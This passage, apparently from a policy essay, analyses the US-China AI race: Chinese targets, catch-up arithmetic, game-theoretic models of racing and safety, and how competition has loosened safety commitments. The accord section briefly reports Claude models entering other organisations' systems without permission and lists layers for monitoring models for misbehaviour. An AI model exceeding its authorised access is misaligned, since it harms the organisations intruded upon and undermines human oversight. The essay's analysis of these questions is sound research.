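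The 2030 goal drops the word "some" from the 2025 goal, so meeting the 2025 goal is little evidence that China will meet the 2030 one. Beijing has set firmer targets before. Five months after the 2017 plan, the industry ministry issued a three-year action plan that ran only to 2020 and included some concrete metrics, which DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) presents as a way to measure progress.

Chips are a better guide to how China does on hard targets. In 2014 it set out to be a global leader in every major part of the semiconductor industry by 2030. Made in China 2025, an industrial programme from 2015, aimed for Chinese suppliers to provide 70 per cent of core components and basic materials by 2025. That year Chinese companies had 41 per cent of the country's market for AI chips, according to figures Chan cites. AI chips are only a small part of what the programme covered, so their market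 share is not a direct test of whether it met its target. Still, the change was fast, since Nvidia had held at least 90 per cent of that market before 2023.

Some of the increase in China's chip self-sufficiency may reflect lost imports. Suppose Southland makes 10 chips a year and buys 100 from Northland. Its own chips are 9 per cent of the total. If Northland then cuts its sales to 15, Southland's share rises to 40 per cent, though it still makes only 10 chips and has far less computing power. Export controls on Nvidia's best chips could have raised China's domestic share in the same way while making its AI goals harder to reach. The controls also led Beijing to make more of its own chips, so some of the increase is real growth.

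The chip record suggests that Chinese targets can show where money and effort will go even when their dates are too optimistic. Adding ten years to the 2014 goal would have produced a more accurate forecast than dismissing it as propaganda.

### The people the targets are for

In the cover notice to *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), the State Council asks provincial governments and ministries to "please carefully implement" the plan. AI Plus opens with much the same list of addressees. Both documents are instructions to officials, who need to know what Beijing will reward and can learn that quite well from a vague national ambition.

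Setting targets can also produce waste. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, told DigiChina that local governments had raced to build data centres to meet regional targets, often without checking whether anyone needed them or the grid could power them. The new five-year plan tries to bring this construction under central control. An adoption target of 90 per cent could have a similar effect if officials count every phone with a chatbot installed as adoption.

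Companies respond to the money that follows the targets, and Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management gives examples in the same forum. The Ministry of Finance has proposed treating Chinese products as 20 per cent cheaper when agencies compare bids, and subsidies have reportedly halved the electricity costs of some data centres that use Chinese chips. Zhipu AI adapted its GLM models to Huawei's chips before the five-year plan was final, because lucrative public contracts had come to require it in practice. Sun's examples make the adoption goals more credible, but the subsidies could also hold back frontier development by steering companies towards chips that are worse for training.

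Announcements also reach rivals and investors. The researcher Meicen Sun, quoted in MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), recalls that five years ago Chinese science policymakers talked about catching up and not falling too far behind. Many researchers found China's new plan more confident. In America, the boldest dates come from companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI called AGI "a near-term thing" in February 2026, a month after Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted something equivalent within one to two years. Costigan thinks such leaders can gain even if they miss their dates. Their forecasts move markets whether or not they come true, so investors have reason to discount them as they would a government minister's.

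### The arithmetic of catching up

Suppose two countries' models improve along straight lines. If the slopes are equal, the lines never meet, and the follower can improve for decades and still be exactly as many months behind. To catch up, it has to cover everything the leader does in the meantime as well as the original gap. If it starts L years behind and wants to draw level in T years, it has to improve faster than the leader by a factor of

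1 + L / T.

Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models lagged American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025. To close a gap of that size by the end of 2030, about four years away, Chinese models would have to improve about 15 per cent faster than American ones for the whole period (1 + 7/48 times as fast). To close it by the end of 2028, they would have to improve 29 per cent faster.

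There is little sign of even a 15 per cent advantage. CAISI's scores up to the spring of 2026 imply that China gained about 43 points a month and America 54, though over different periods. If those rates continued, China's lag would grow by more than two months a year.

More recent figures also suggest a wider gap. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reports that on 8 December no Chinese model was in the top ten of the Artificial Analysis index. The best, MiniMax-M4, was 18 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, up from a gap of 4 points in January. Part of the increase came from a change in the test, which now gives 60 per cent of the weight to unpublished questions. But in little more than a month the best American score had risen by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1.

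The leader's progress may also be speeding up. According to the same article, the share of Anthropic's research and development led by its own Claude models has risen from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent. If better models speed up work on their successors, being ahead can help the leader improve faster, and a follower improving at a steady rate will fall further behind each year.

The best evidence for the opposite view is UK AISI's estimate of the lag in hacking, whose midpoint fell from 8 months to 5.5 in about a year. At that rate, the lag would reach zero in another 2.2 years, around September 2028.

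That date depends almost entirely on which two numbers the line goes through.

| Starting lag (months) | Lag in mid-2026 (months) | When the lag reaches zero |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (midpoint for 2025) | 5.5 (midpoint) | Around September 2028 |
| 10 (top of the 2025 range) | 4 (bottom of the range) | Early 2027 |
| 6 (bottom of the 2025 range) | 7 (top of the range) | Never; the lag is growing |
| 6 (midpoint in December 2025) | 5.5 (midpoint) | Around the end of 2032 |

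The last row starts from the UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which put the gap at four to eight months in December 2025. The report relied on outside data that was not specific to hacking, so the row's two figures aren't really comparable. The same is true of many pairs of figures that commentators compare.

There are other reasons to distrust the 2028 date. The July figure comes from two open models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and covers only hacking. UK AISI itself warned that the result did not predict whether open models would repeat the big jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. In December it judged that the gap had "broadly held" since July, so the narrowing may already have stopped. The last few months of a lag are probably the hardest to close, because a company that learns partly by copying has less to copy as it catches up.

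### Forecasts and how to check them

In May 2026 Amodei said China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Around mid-2026 Elon Musk forecast that China would "probably" have a model as good as Claude Fable 5 in the first quarter of 2027. The head of a Chinese competitor of Anthropic replied that it wouldn't take that long, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says that China will have a Fable 5-class AI model*.

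On hacking, the Chinese executive looks closer to the truth so far. Claude Mythos 5 came out in the same month as Fable 5, and about four months later Kimi K3.1 Pro did roughly as well at hacking. On general ability, the growing gap on the Artificial Analysis index suggests that the sceptics were closer to the truth over the autumn.

State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* predicts that a Chinese company will overtake American companies on a major leaderboard, and asks whether it could stay ahead long enough to change how the market sees the race. The leaderboard prediction is easy to check, but a ranking based on users' votes is weak evidence of how well models do hard tasks, and market opinion is even weaker evidence.

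A better test of parity would use held-out benchmarks in several fields, including hacking. A Chinese model would have to match the best American model within about a month of the American model's release. Chinese companies would have to repeat this after the next round of American releases, because one success could result from luck or from a pause between American releases.

The 2028 extrapolation can be tested in mid-2027, when UK AISI should find a lag of about three months if the trend holds. If it still finds a lag of four to seven months, there will be no downward trend to extrapolate.

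The 2030 goal is the hardest to check, because the Chinese government has never defined a "primary AI innovation center". An outside group could choose the measures now, while nobody knows which country they will favour. If the choice is left until 2030, each government will be able to pick the measures on which it leads. The measures might include which country has the best model on unpublished tests, each country's share of the most-cited papers, and the use of AI in factories.

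## What theory says about racing and safety

A country that is ahead in AI can use some of its lead for safety investment, meaning time, money and compute spent on making an AI system safe instead of making it more capable sooner. How much it uses depends on how close its rival is and how much it minds losing. Economists, political scientists and philosophers have modeled this choice mathematically, mostly by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of decisions from which nobody can gain by changing only their own.

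### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the model that much of the later work starts from. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first powerful AI, which works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works safely. Here e is enmity, or how much a team dislikes losing to a rival. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

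Suppose Northland leads Southland by Δ (delta), both countries know this, and Northland chooses safety s. Southland can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to Southland, because its AI works with that probability. Losing is worth s(1 − e). Southland will therefore cut its safety and overtake if

s − Δ > s(1 − e), or equivalently s > Δ/e.

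Northland can raise its safety to Δ/e without losing the race. Any lower level would add risk and gain it nothing. Its safety in equilibrium is therefore Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is more than 1.

With a lead of 0.3 and e = 1, Northland's safety is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70 per cent. If e falls to 0.5, its safety rises to 0.6 and the risk falls to 40 per cent. Northland could not choose a safety level of 0.8 in the second case, because Southland could then win with safety just under 0.5. Winning would be worth almost 0.5 to Southland, while losing would be worth only 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

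| Northland's lead (Δ) | Risk of disaster if e = 1 | Risk of disaster if e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

Close races are riskier in this model because a follower can overturn a small lead with a small cut in safety, so the leader has to cut first.

The lead is measured in the same units as safety. If dropping all safety work would save a developer a year, a lead of four months is a Δ of one third and a lead of eight months is a Δ of two thirds. With e = 1, the risk of disaster is then 67 per cent at four months and 33 per cent at eight, so the disagreement over the size of the American lead would matter a great deal. But if dropping all safety work saved only a month, either lead would be more than enough for complete safety.

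### Whether it is safer to know

Armstrong and colleagues also asked what happens when the teams know less. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ (mu). When μ is large, differences in capability matter more than cutting corners. Their formulas give these risks for two teams in two settings.

| What the teams know | Skill matters a lot, bitter rivals (μ = 2, e = 1) | Skill matters little, milder rivals (μ = 0.5, e = 0.5) |
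|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, even their own | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks if it is weak, because it is probably behind. But a weak team rarely wins, because its rival must also be weak. When both capabilities are public, two strong teams will also cut safety if they are nearly level. Learning a rival's position therefore raises risk by nine percentage points in the first setting. In the second setting it lowers risk by eleven points, because even the strongest possible team would take large risks if it did not know its rival's capability.

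Real research also involves luck, which Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added to the model. In their version, a country whose score is higher by k wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−mk)),

where e is here the mathematical constant 2.718. They call m the decisiveness of the race. With a score advantage of 0.3, a country wins 57 per cent of the time if m = 1, 86 per cent if m = 6 and almost always if m = 20.

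In their main example (μ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9), public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m is below 6 and riskier when it is above. A country gains little by cutting safety when luck decides most of the race, and two countries that can see they are level have the most to gain from relaxing. Public knowledge does not always add much risk. With no luck and the same values of μ and enmity, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of about 49 per cent whether knowledge is public or private.

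Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s as an example of danger from private knowledge. American officials believed they were behind and built quickly, and the authors think the Soviet Union might have prevented this by credibly revealing how few missiles it had. But the case fits their model only loosely, because countries in the model are uncertain about their rivals but not systematically wrong, while American estimates were too high for nearly four years.

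In the two-team formula, underestimating a lead can raise the risk of disaster. Suppose that e = 1 and Northland's real lead is 0.5, but its intelligence agency exaggerates Southland's strength and reports a lead of only 0.1. Northland then chooses safety of 0.1, and the risk of disaster is 90 per cent. An accurate estimate would lower that risk to 50 per cent for everyone.

Now suppose the real lead is 0.1 and the agency reports 0.5. Northland chooses safety of 0.5. If Southland notices the mistake, it can win with safety just under 0.4. Northland then loses the race, but the risk of disaster is about 60 per cent, rather than the 90 per cent that an accurate report would have led to. A government that cares mainly about winning will therefore fear underestimating its rival more than overestimating it, as Garthoff found that American intelligence officers did.

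Better intelligence is most likely to reduce risk when it corrects an exaggerated threat or shows that the gap is wide, and most likely to add risk when it reveals a near tie in a race that small advantages will decide. These models don't justify keeping governments ignorant, because they assume each country chooses its level of safety only once and can't respond to what it later sees its rival do.

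Close races are not always the most dangerous, because a follower desperate to avoid losing may gamble when it is far behind. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or if the follower is not very capable, the follower will use a risky technology only if it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in an earlier version of that work, a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high.

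### When the size of the disaster deters nobody

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) argues that the danger of a disaster, however large, would not make both countries stop racing if the disaster would hurt them equally.

In Tan's model, two countries decide whether to deploy artificial general intelligence. The first to deploy gets nearly the whole prize, worth V, and pays a cost I. The AI is safe with probability π. If it isn't, each country loses D, whichever deployed it. Tan assumes that if one country waits, the other will deploy.

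Suppose that V = 3, I = 1, D = 20 and π = 0.8, and that the second country gets none of the prize. If Northland deploys first, it expects

0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 20 − 1 = −2.6.

If Southland deploys first, Northland expects −0.2 × 20 = −4. Northland therefore deploys, even though it expects to end up worse off than if nobody had. Doubling D to 40 changes Northland's expected payoff to −6.6 if it deploys and −8 if Southland deploys first, so deploying is still better by 1.4. The expected loss from disaster is the same in both cases, so it cancels when Northland compares them.

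Northland will race to deploy if V is above I/π, which is 1.25 here. Deployment is worthwhile in its own right only if V is above (I + (1 − π)D)/π, which is 6.25. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If D is 40, the top of the region rises to 11.25 while the bottom stays at 1.25, so a worse disaster makes the region larger.

The result depends on the disaster being shared. If it harmed only the country that deployed, D would no longer cancel out, and Northland would wait unless V exceeded 6.25.

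Tan also shows that fear can make a country deploy sooner. Suppose Northland thinks its own AI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and Southland's has only a 70 per cent chance. Northland's expected loss from letting Southland go first is now 0.3 × 20 = 6. Its expected loss from deploying an AI that is worth nothing is 0.2 × 20 + 1 = 5, so it would do that to keep Southland from going first.

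The argument's weak point is the assumption that the rival will deploy. If neither country deploys, each gets 0, which is much better than −2.6. If Northland expected Southland to wait, it would wait too. Tan replies that he is describing a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other is accelerating. His model shows what follows from that assumption, but not whether it is true.

### A prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game

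People who say a pause is impossible usually have a prisoner's dilemma in mind. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. An agreement to pause therefore needs penalties, because each country gains by breaking it. In a coordination game, each country wants to do what the other does, so it will pause if it expects the other to pause. An agreement then mainly needs to make each country confident that the other will pause.

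Tan's suicide region is a coordination game if both countries are free to wait, because each does best by matching its rival, deploying if the rival deploys and waiting if it waits. A RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which Tan discusses, similarly found that mutual restraint can be stable when the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) worked out when each kind of game applies to superintelligence. In their model, two countries each choose once whether to race or pause. Racing makes a country more likely to win, but its win then carries a 15 per cent risk of disaster, compared with no risk if it pauses and wins. A safe win is worth 1 and a disaster is a loss of C for both countries, so C measures how bad a disaster is compared with how good winning is.

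The table gives Northland's expected payoff, calculated with their formulas, assuming the countries are equally capable, the loser of a safe race gets nothing, and luck plays a fairly small part.

| Northland | Southland | C = 1 | C = 4 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Races | Pauses | 0.57 | 0.20 | −0.53 |
| Pauses | Races | 0.06 | −0.31 | −1.04 |
| Races | Races | 0.28 | −0.18 | −1.08 |

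At C = 1 this is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing gives Northland 0.57 instead of 0.50 if Southland pauses, and 0.28 instead of 0.06 if Southland races, so Northland always races. At C = 4 it is a coordination game, because Northland does best by doing the same as Southland. At C = 10 Northland pauses whatever Southland does. The first change happens at about C = 1.6 and the second at about C = 8.9.

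Roussel and colleagues disagree with Tan about whether a worse disaster can stop a race because their models differ on whether one country can reduce the risk by slowing down alone. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a country that pauses while its rival races still has an 18 per cent chance of winning, and would then win safely. If the disaster would be bad enough, that reduction in risk is worth more than a better chance of victory. In Tan's model, a country that holds back does nothing to reduce the risk.

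A clear lead also changes these results, because it makes the leader more willing to slow down but gives the follower more reason to exploit the pause. If Northland's lead is twice the advantage that a country gets from racing, Northland will pause whatever Southland does. Southland will join it only if C is above about 3.9, and otherwise it will race in the hope of overtaking.

The model uses "pause" in an unusual sense, in which both countries still continue to superintelligence and one of them wins, but with no risk at all. The case for a pause would be weaker if extra time added only a little safety. Someone like Nate Soares, who doubts that developers could make such a system safe in the time available, would reject the model because it leaves out the option of never building one.

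Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are moving towards higher values of C. They cite open letters from researchers, American opinion polls, and the safety institutes that Britain set up in November 2023 and the United States set up afterwards. This is reasonable evidence that concern has spread, but it doesn't establish whether leaders in Washington or Beijing think a disaster would be four times as bad as winning would be good. If the two governments put C on different sides of 1.6, one would be in a prisoner's dilemma and the other in a coordination game.

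### Hidden progress and a slower pace

Countries can watch each other and change course many times, which the models so far do not allow. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, studied two firms that can change speed at any moment, and thought their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g that is slower than the firms' top speed. Pacing means advancing only as fast as safety knowledge does. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

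Suppose the disaster arrives at a constant rate λ whenever capability is ahead of safety. If both firms race instead of pacing, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). When λ is below this threshold, the risk is too small to deter either firm from racing, so pacing cannot last. A firm whose rival will race regardless gives up more growth by slowing down, (1 − g)α, so racing remains an equilibrium until λ exceeds this second threshold. When λ is strictly between the two thresholds, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and both firms would prefer pacing.

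With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up to g = 0.8, they fall to 0.2 and 0.4. A danger of 0.45 would leave the firms racing at the slower rate of safety research, but it rules out racing at the faster rate. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain because a firm that keeps pace with it gives up less growth.

Fudenberg and Koh then assumed that each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay, when the rival deploys its model. A firm that is supposed to be pacing can then race in secret and build up a lead before its rival reacts. In the middle range of risk, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough. With the values above, a discount rate of 3 and λ = 0.9, their formula gives a maximum delay of about 0.6 units of time, which falls to 0.2 at λ = 0.7. If the unit is a year, that is about seven months and ten weeks,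 respectively. These values are illustrative and are not estimates for real companies.

A firm has less to gain from cheating if it knows its rival will notice and respond, so better information helps in a repeated race, though it can do harm in a race where each side decides only once. This supports the case for intelligence or inspections that reveal models before their release, especially if Anthropic and OpenAI are holding back much stronger models than they sell. But information won't help if the risk is so low that both firms would race anyway.

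Tan expects monitoring to have a different effect near the end of a race. While both countries are far from a powerful AI, proof that the rival is not close would let the leader slow down. Later, a follower that learned its rival was about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system of its own. Tan does not derive this formally, but it is consistent with the finding of Emery-Xu and colleagues that public knowledge is most dangerous in decisive races.

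### How large the effect of racing could be

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a quantitative model of a race among three AI labs. The race runs from an AI that can automate machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its compute to spend on making its models more capable. A lab that reaches the end of the race earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the future profits of all three.

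| Situation | Length of the period (months) | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 18 | 75% |
| Two labs race | 28 | 53% |
| Three labs, no prize for arriving early | 55 | 12% |
| One rule for all three labs | 69 | 6% |
| One rule, with at most 12 months of delay | 30 | 47% |

The labs race because each one alone would require a much larger reduction in danger to accept another month of delay than the three would require together. Together, they would accept the month if it lowered the cumulative hazard (the total danger added up over the period) by 0.25 percentage points, enough to make up for receiving their profits later. A single racing lab would require 8.3 points. Of these, 0.25 make up for its own later profits, 0.5 arise because it counts only a third of the danger it creates, and 7.5 arise because delay lowers its chance of winning the prize.

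If one lab alone slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut the share of compute they spend on research from 50 to 35 per cent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction that the rule would achieve if it bound all three labs.

These numbers follow from Gan's assumptions, not from measurements of the effect of racing. He took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half their compute on research. If he starts from a 25 per cent probability of catastrophe, the common rule lowers it to about 4 per cent, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. If he starts below about 12 per cent, no strength of contest makes labs race at the speed he assumes.

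The rule in the table is also extreme, because it would cut capability research to 0.06 per cent of each lab's compute, close to a halt. The version with at most a year of delay is a better guide to what a government might attempt, and under it the probability of catastrophe is still 47 per cent.

### Results that hold under other assumptions

The most consistent result is that races are safer when losing is less bad. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, risk falls as enmity falls. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a smaller advantage for the winner makes a mutual pause easier. In Tan's example, the suicide region disappears if the second country gets about 44 per cent of the prize, because neither country would then deploy before doing so was in their joint interest. With an equal split, neither would have a reason to hurry.

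Races are also generally safer when cutting corners is less likely to decide the winner. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, doubling the amount of luck lowers the harm a disaster must do for both sides to pause from 1.6 to about 0.8. Similarly, in Gan's model, making the prize depend half as much on arriving early cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 49 per cent. Official statements that AI progress is certain and that the next few months will decide the race could therefore make the race more dangerous, even if those statements are wrong.

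The effect of adding competitors is less consistent. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more teams usually raise the risk. But they can lower it if skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, because a weak team that takes large risks is less likely to win against more rivals. Gan found that more labs meant more total risk in every case he calculated, although each lab may slow down if every new lab brings its own danger.

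Most of these models also end when one side wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues tried a version in which the loser's precautions matter too, for example because the loser runs dangerous tests of its own. Both countries then invest less in safety, since each gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. A race that leaves several countries with powerful AI could therefore be riskier than a race with one winner.

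Whether the threat of a shared disaster restrains countries depends on the choices they have. In Tan's model it restrains no one, because if one country doesn't deploy, its rival will. In Fudenberg and Koh's model it can sustain a slower pace, because a firm that slows down to protect its own profits also protects its rival's.

Another assumption, that safety work always slows a developer down, is doubtful for AI. A model that follows instructions reliably is safer and also more useful. Suppose that a fraction h of the cost of safety work pays for itself in capability. Southland would have to give up more safety to overtake, and Northland's safety in the two-team model would become

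Δ / (e(1 − h)).

With Δ = 0.3, e = 1 and h = 0.5, it is 0.6 instead of 0.3, the same increase that doubling the lead would give. If h were 1, safety work would not set a country back in the race, and neither country would cut it.

Developers may use part of a safety gain to go faster. In Gan's model, better safety research lowers the danger, but the labs respond by speeding up, which cancels between 26 and 34 per cent of the benefit in most of the cases he tested. If every lab must devote 25 per cent of its compute to safety instead of 5 per cent, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 per cent, while the share used for capability research rises from 50 to 75 per cent.

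### What the models cannot tell us

We can't use these models to work out how dangerous the race between the United States and China is, because that depends on quantities nobody has measured, such as how much each government minds losing, how much luck is involved and how bad a disaster would be. Modest changes in these quantities can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game or reverse the effect of having better intelligence about a rival.

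The models also treat each country as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American president faces elections and may prefer policies that produce results within four years. A government that wanted to pause would have to restrain several companies that were also racing each other, and the three labs in Gan's model could all be in one country.

More time always increases safety in most of the models, but it may not in reality. Gan shows that if safety researchers learned nothing during a delay, slowing down would only lengthen the period of danger, and even a common rule would not slow the labs.

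Of the missing numbers, the easiest to obtain would be how many months safety work adds to developing a frontier model. Companies could record when a model was ready for release and how long they then spent on safety tests and repairs, though they would also have to estimate how much compute safety research took from other work. If the total were a few weeks, a lead of several months would be ample by Armstrong and colleagues' reasoning. If it were a year or more, the leader would still be under pressure to cut corners, even with the largest American lead estimated from direct testing.

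## What competition has done to safety in practice

In theory, a developer with a rival close behind will spend less on safety. To find out whether states have this effect on each other, researchers would need to see safety investment change because a foreign rival gained or lost ground. Most of the public evidence is about companies, which compete with domestic firms as well as foreign ones.

Evidence that rivalry between states affects safety is strong if safety investment changed after a foreign rival's position did and nothing else explains the change. It is moderate if decision-makers gave the rivalry as their reason, and weak if their conduct is merely consistent with it. By this standard, the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 is moderate evidence that rivalry reduces caution, and nearly all the other evidence from 2025 and 2026 is weak.

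### The Pentagon's AI strategy

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, told senior officials and commanders to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems that do not fully behave as people intend. He gave the order in the AI Acceleration Strategy, a memorandum from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon.

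Hegseth called military AI a race in which "speed wins". He wants the armed forces to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute, and Hegseth's list of barriers includes testing, evaluation and certification. In a speech covered in Air University's *War Department SWAT team removes barriers to efficient AI development*, he said the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks". He ordered the department to measure how fast it deploys AI, how much people use it and what it does for missions, but the public text has no measure of accidents.

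This is the best evidence available because the person who made the decision gave the race as his reason, but it doesn't show that rivalry with China made American military AI less safe. The public text mentions "adversaries" but never China. Hegseth also complained about outdated bureaucracy, which he might have wanted to cut even without a foreign rival. And the board's power to waive tests doesn't show that it has waived any. The department could settle that last point by publishing how many tests the board has waived and for which systems.

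Hegseth also wanted AI contracts to allow "any lawful use", which conflicts with some companies' own rules. Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract, but talks broke down when it refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. According to The Cipher Brief, the Pentagon then named Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the first time it had used that label against an American company, and Anthropic sued. A defence ministry could object to a supplier's restrictions in peacetime too, so the dispute is weak evidence about the effects of rivalry. But other companies that want Pentagon contracts have now seen that keeping such restrictions can get a company labelled a supply-chain risk.

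### "China" as an argument against regulation

David Sacks is the best-known American to argue that safety rules could make the United States lose the race, but others have made similar arguments. In June 2026, Z.ai's new GLM-5.2 caused alarm in Washington while officials were still debating how to release Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, pictured Chinese military hackers laughing at "the Americans fighting between themselves." A security researcher in the same article feared that limiting access to the best American models would leave defenders less able to anticipate threats.

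Fear of China did not always decide what the government did that month. It had withdrawn both models over security concerns, and it did not immediately restore them when GLM-5.2 appeared. Fable was apparently on sale again by 1 July. Officials may have sped up their checks because of the Chinese model, or they may simply have finished them.

People who cite China as a reason to oppose AI regulation may also have other reasons. If China is their main concern, their opposition should soften as the American lead grows. That lead grew on general tests in the autumn of 2026, but Trump kept resisting new safety rules. This suggests that China was not his main reason, though one autumn is weak evidence.

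### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump had ordered federal agencies that day to use the term "super intelligence" for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) sets out the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should have.

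| Layer | Task |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models for dangerous abilities and misbehaviour during training and use, and stop them from hacking other systems |
| Internal checking team | Confirm that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds |
| Independent outside auditor | Assess whether the controls work |
| Independent committee of the board | Receive reports from all of the above and make sure the company acts on them |

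The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set common standards. The accord creates no new legal requirements, though it leaves room for laws later. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". The Straits Times (2026) reported in *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* that Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

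If the companies keep to these terms, they will spend more on safety while still racing. A run of accidents at American companies prompted the accord. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. The race may partly explain why the accord is weak, since Trump treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy, though he might have preferred self-policing anyway. Three days after the accord, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that he had turned down joint work with Beijing, so nothing in the accord depends on what Chinese companies do.

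### Safety promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic both have safety rules that take competitors' actions into account. OpenAI's clause dates from April 2025 and is part of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards a dangerous model needs. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks in the world had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still referred readers to this version in September 2026.

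Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its original policy's pledge to stop training, whatever other companies did, if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July and was still current in December, argues that if one careful company stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

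Anthropic's safety promises now depend on how close its competitors are and how strong their safeguards are. If it has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it promises to delay development until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained. That promise lapses if Anthropic comes to believe its lead is no longer significant. If every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, Anthropic promises to match or exceed them, delaying development if necessary. It has made no firm promise to delay in the case that worries people most, a close race against a careless rival, though it writes that it would "strongly consider" a pause.

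Anthropic's promise, which holds only while its rivals are far behind, is almost what the two-team model predicts a leader will do. It also makes estimates of the lag matter to safety, because an exaggerated report of a rival's progress could release Anthropic from the promise. That rival could be Chinese, but after Chinese models fell back that autumn, it was most likely to be American.

These texts are moderate evidence that competition in general weakens safety commitments, because Anthropic gave competition as its reason. They are weak evidence about competition between states, since neither company's clause distinguishes foreign rivals from domestic ones. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, also points out that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard it already had. GovAI disliked the new policy at first. It noted that a demanding standard for protecting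 model weights from theft, which Anthropic had committed to under the old policy, had become a recommendation for the whole industry.

Anthropic changed its promise because of a race it expected. It said the situation it feared, in which a careful developer stops and careless ones carry on, had "not yet arisen". If OpenAI ever used its clause, it would have to say so publicly, which would provide better evidence. An announcement that named Moonshot or DeepSeek would be direct evidence that foreign competition had loosened an American company's safeguards.

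### Shorter tests and longer pauses

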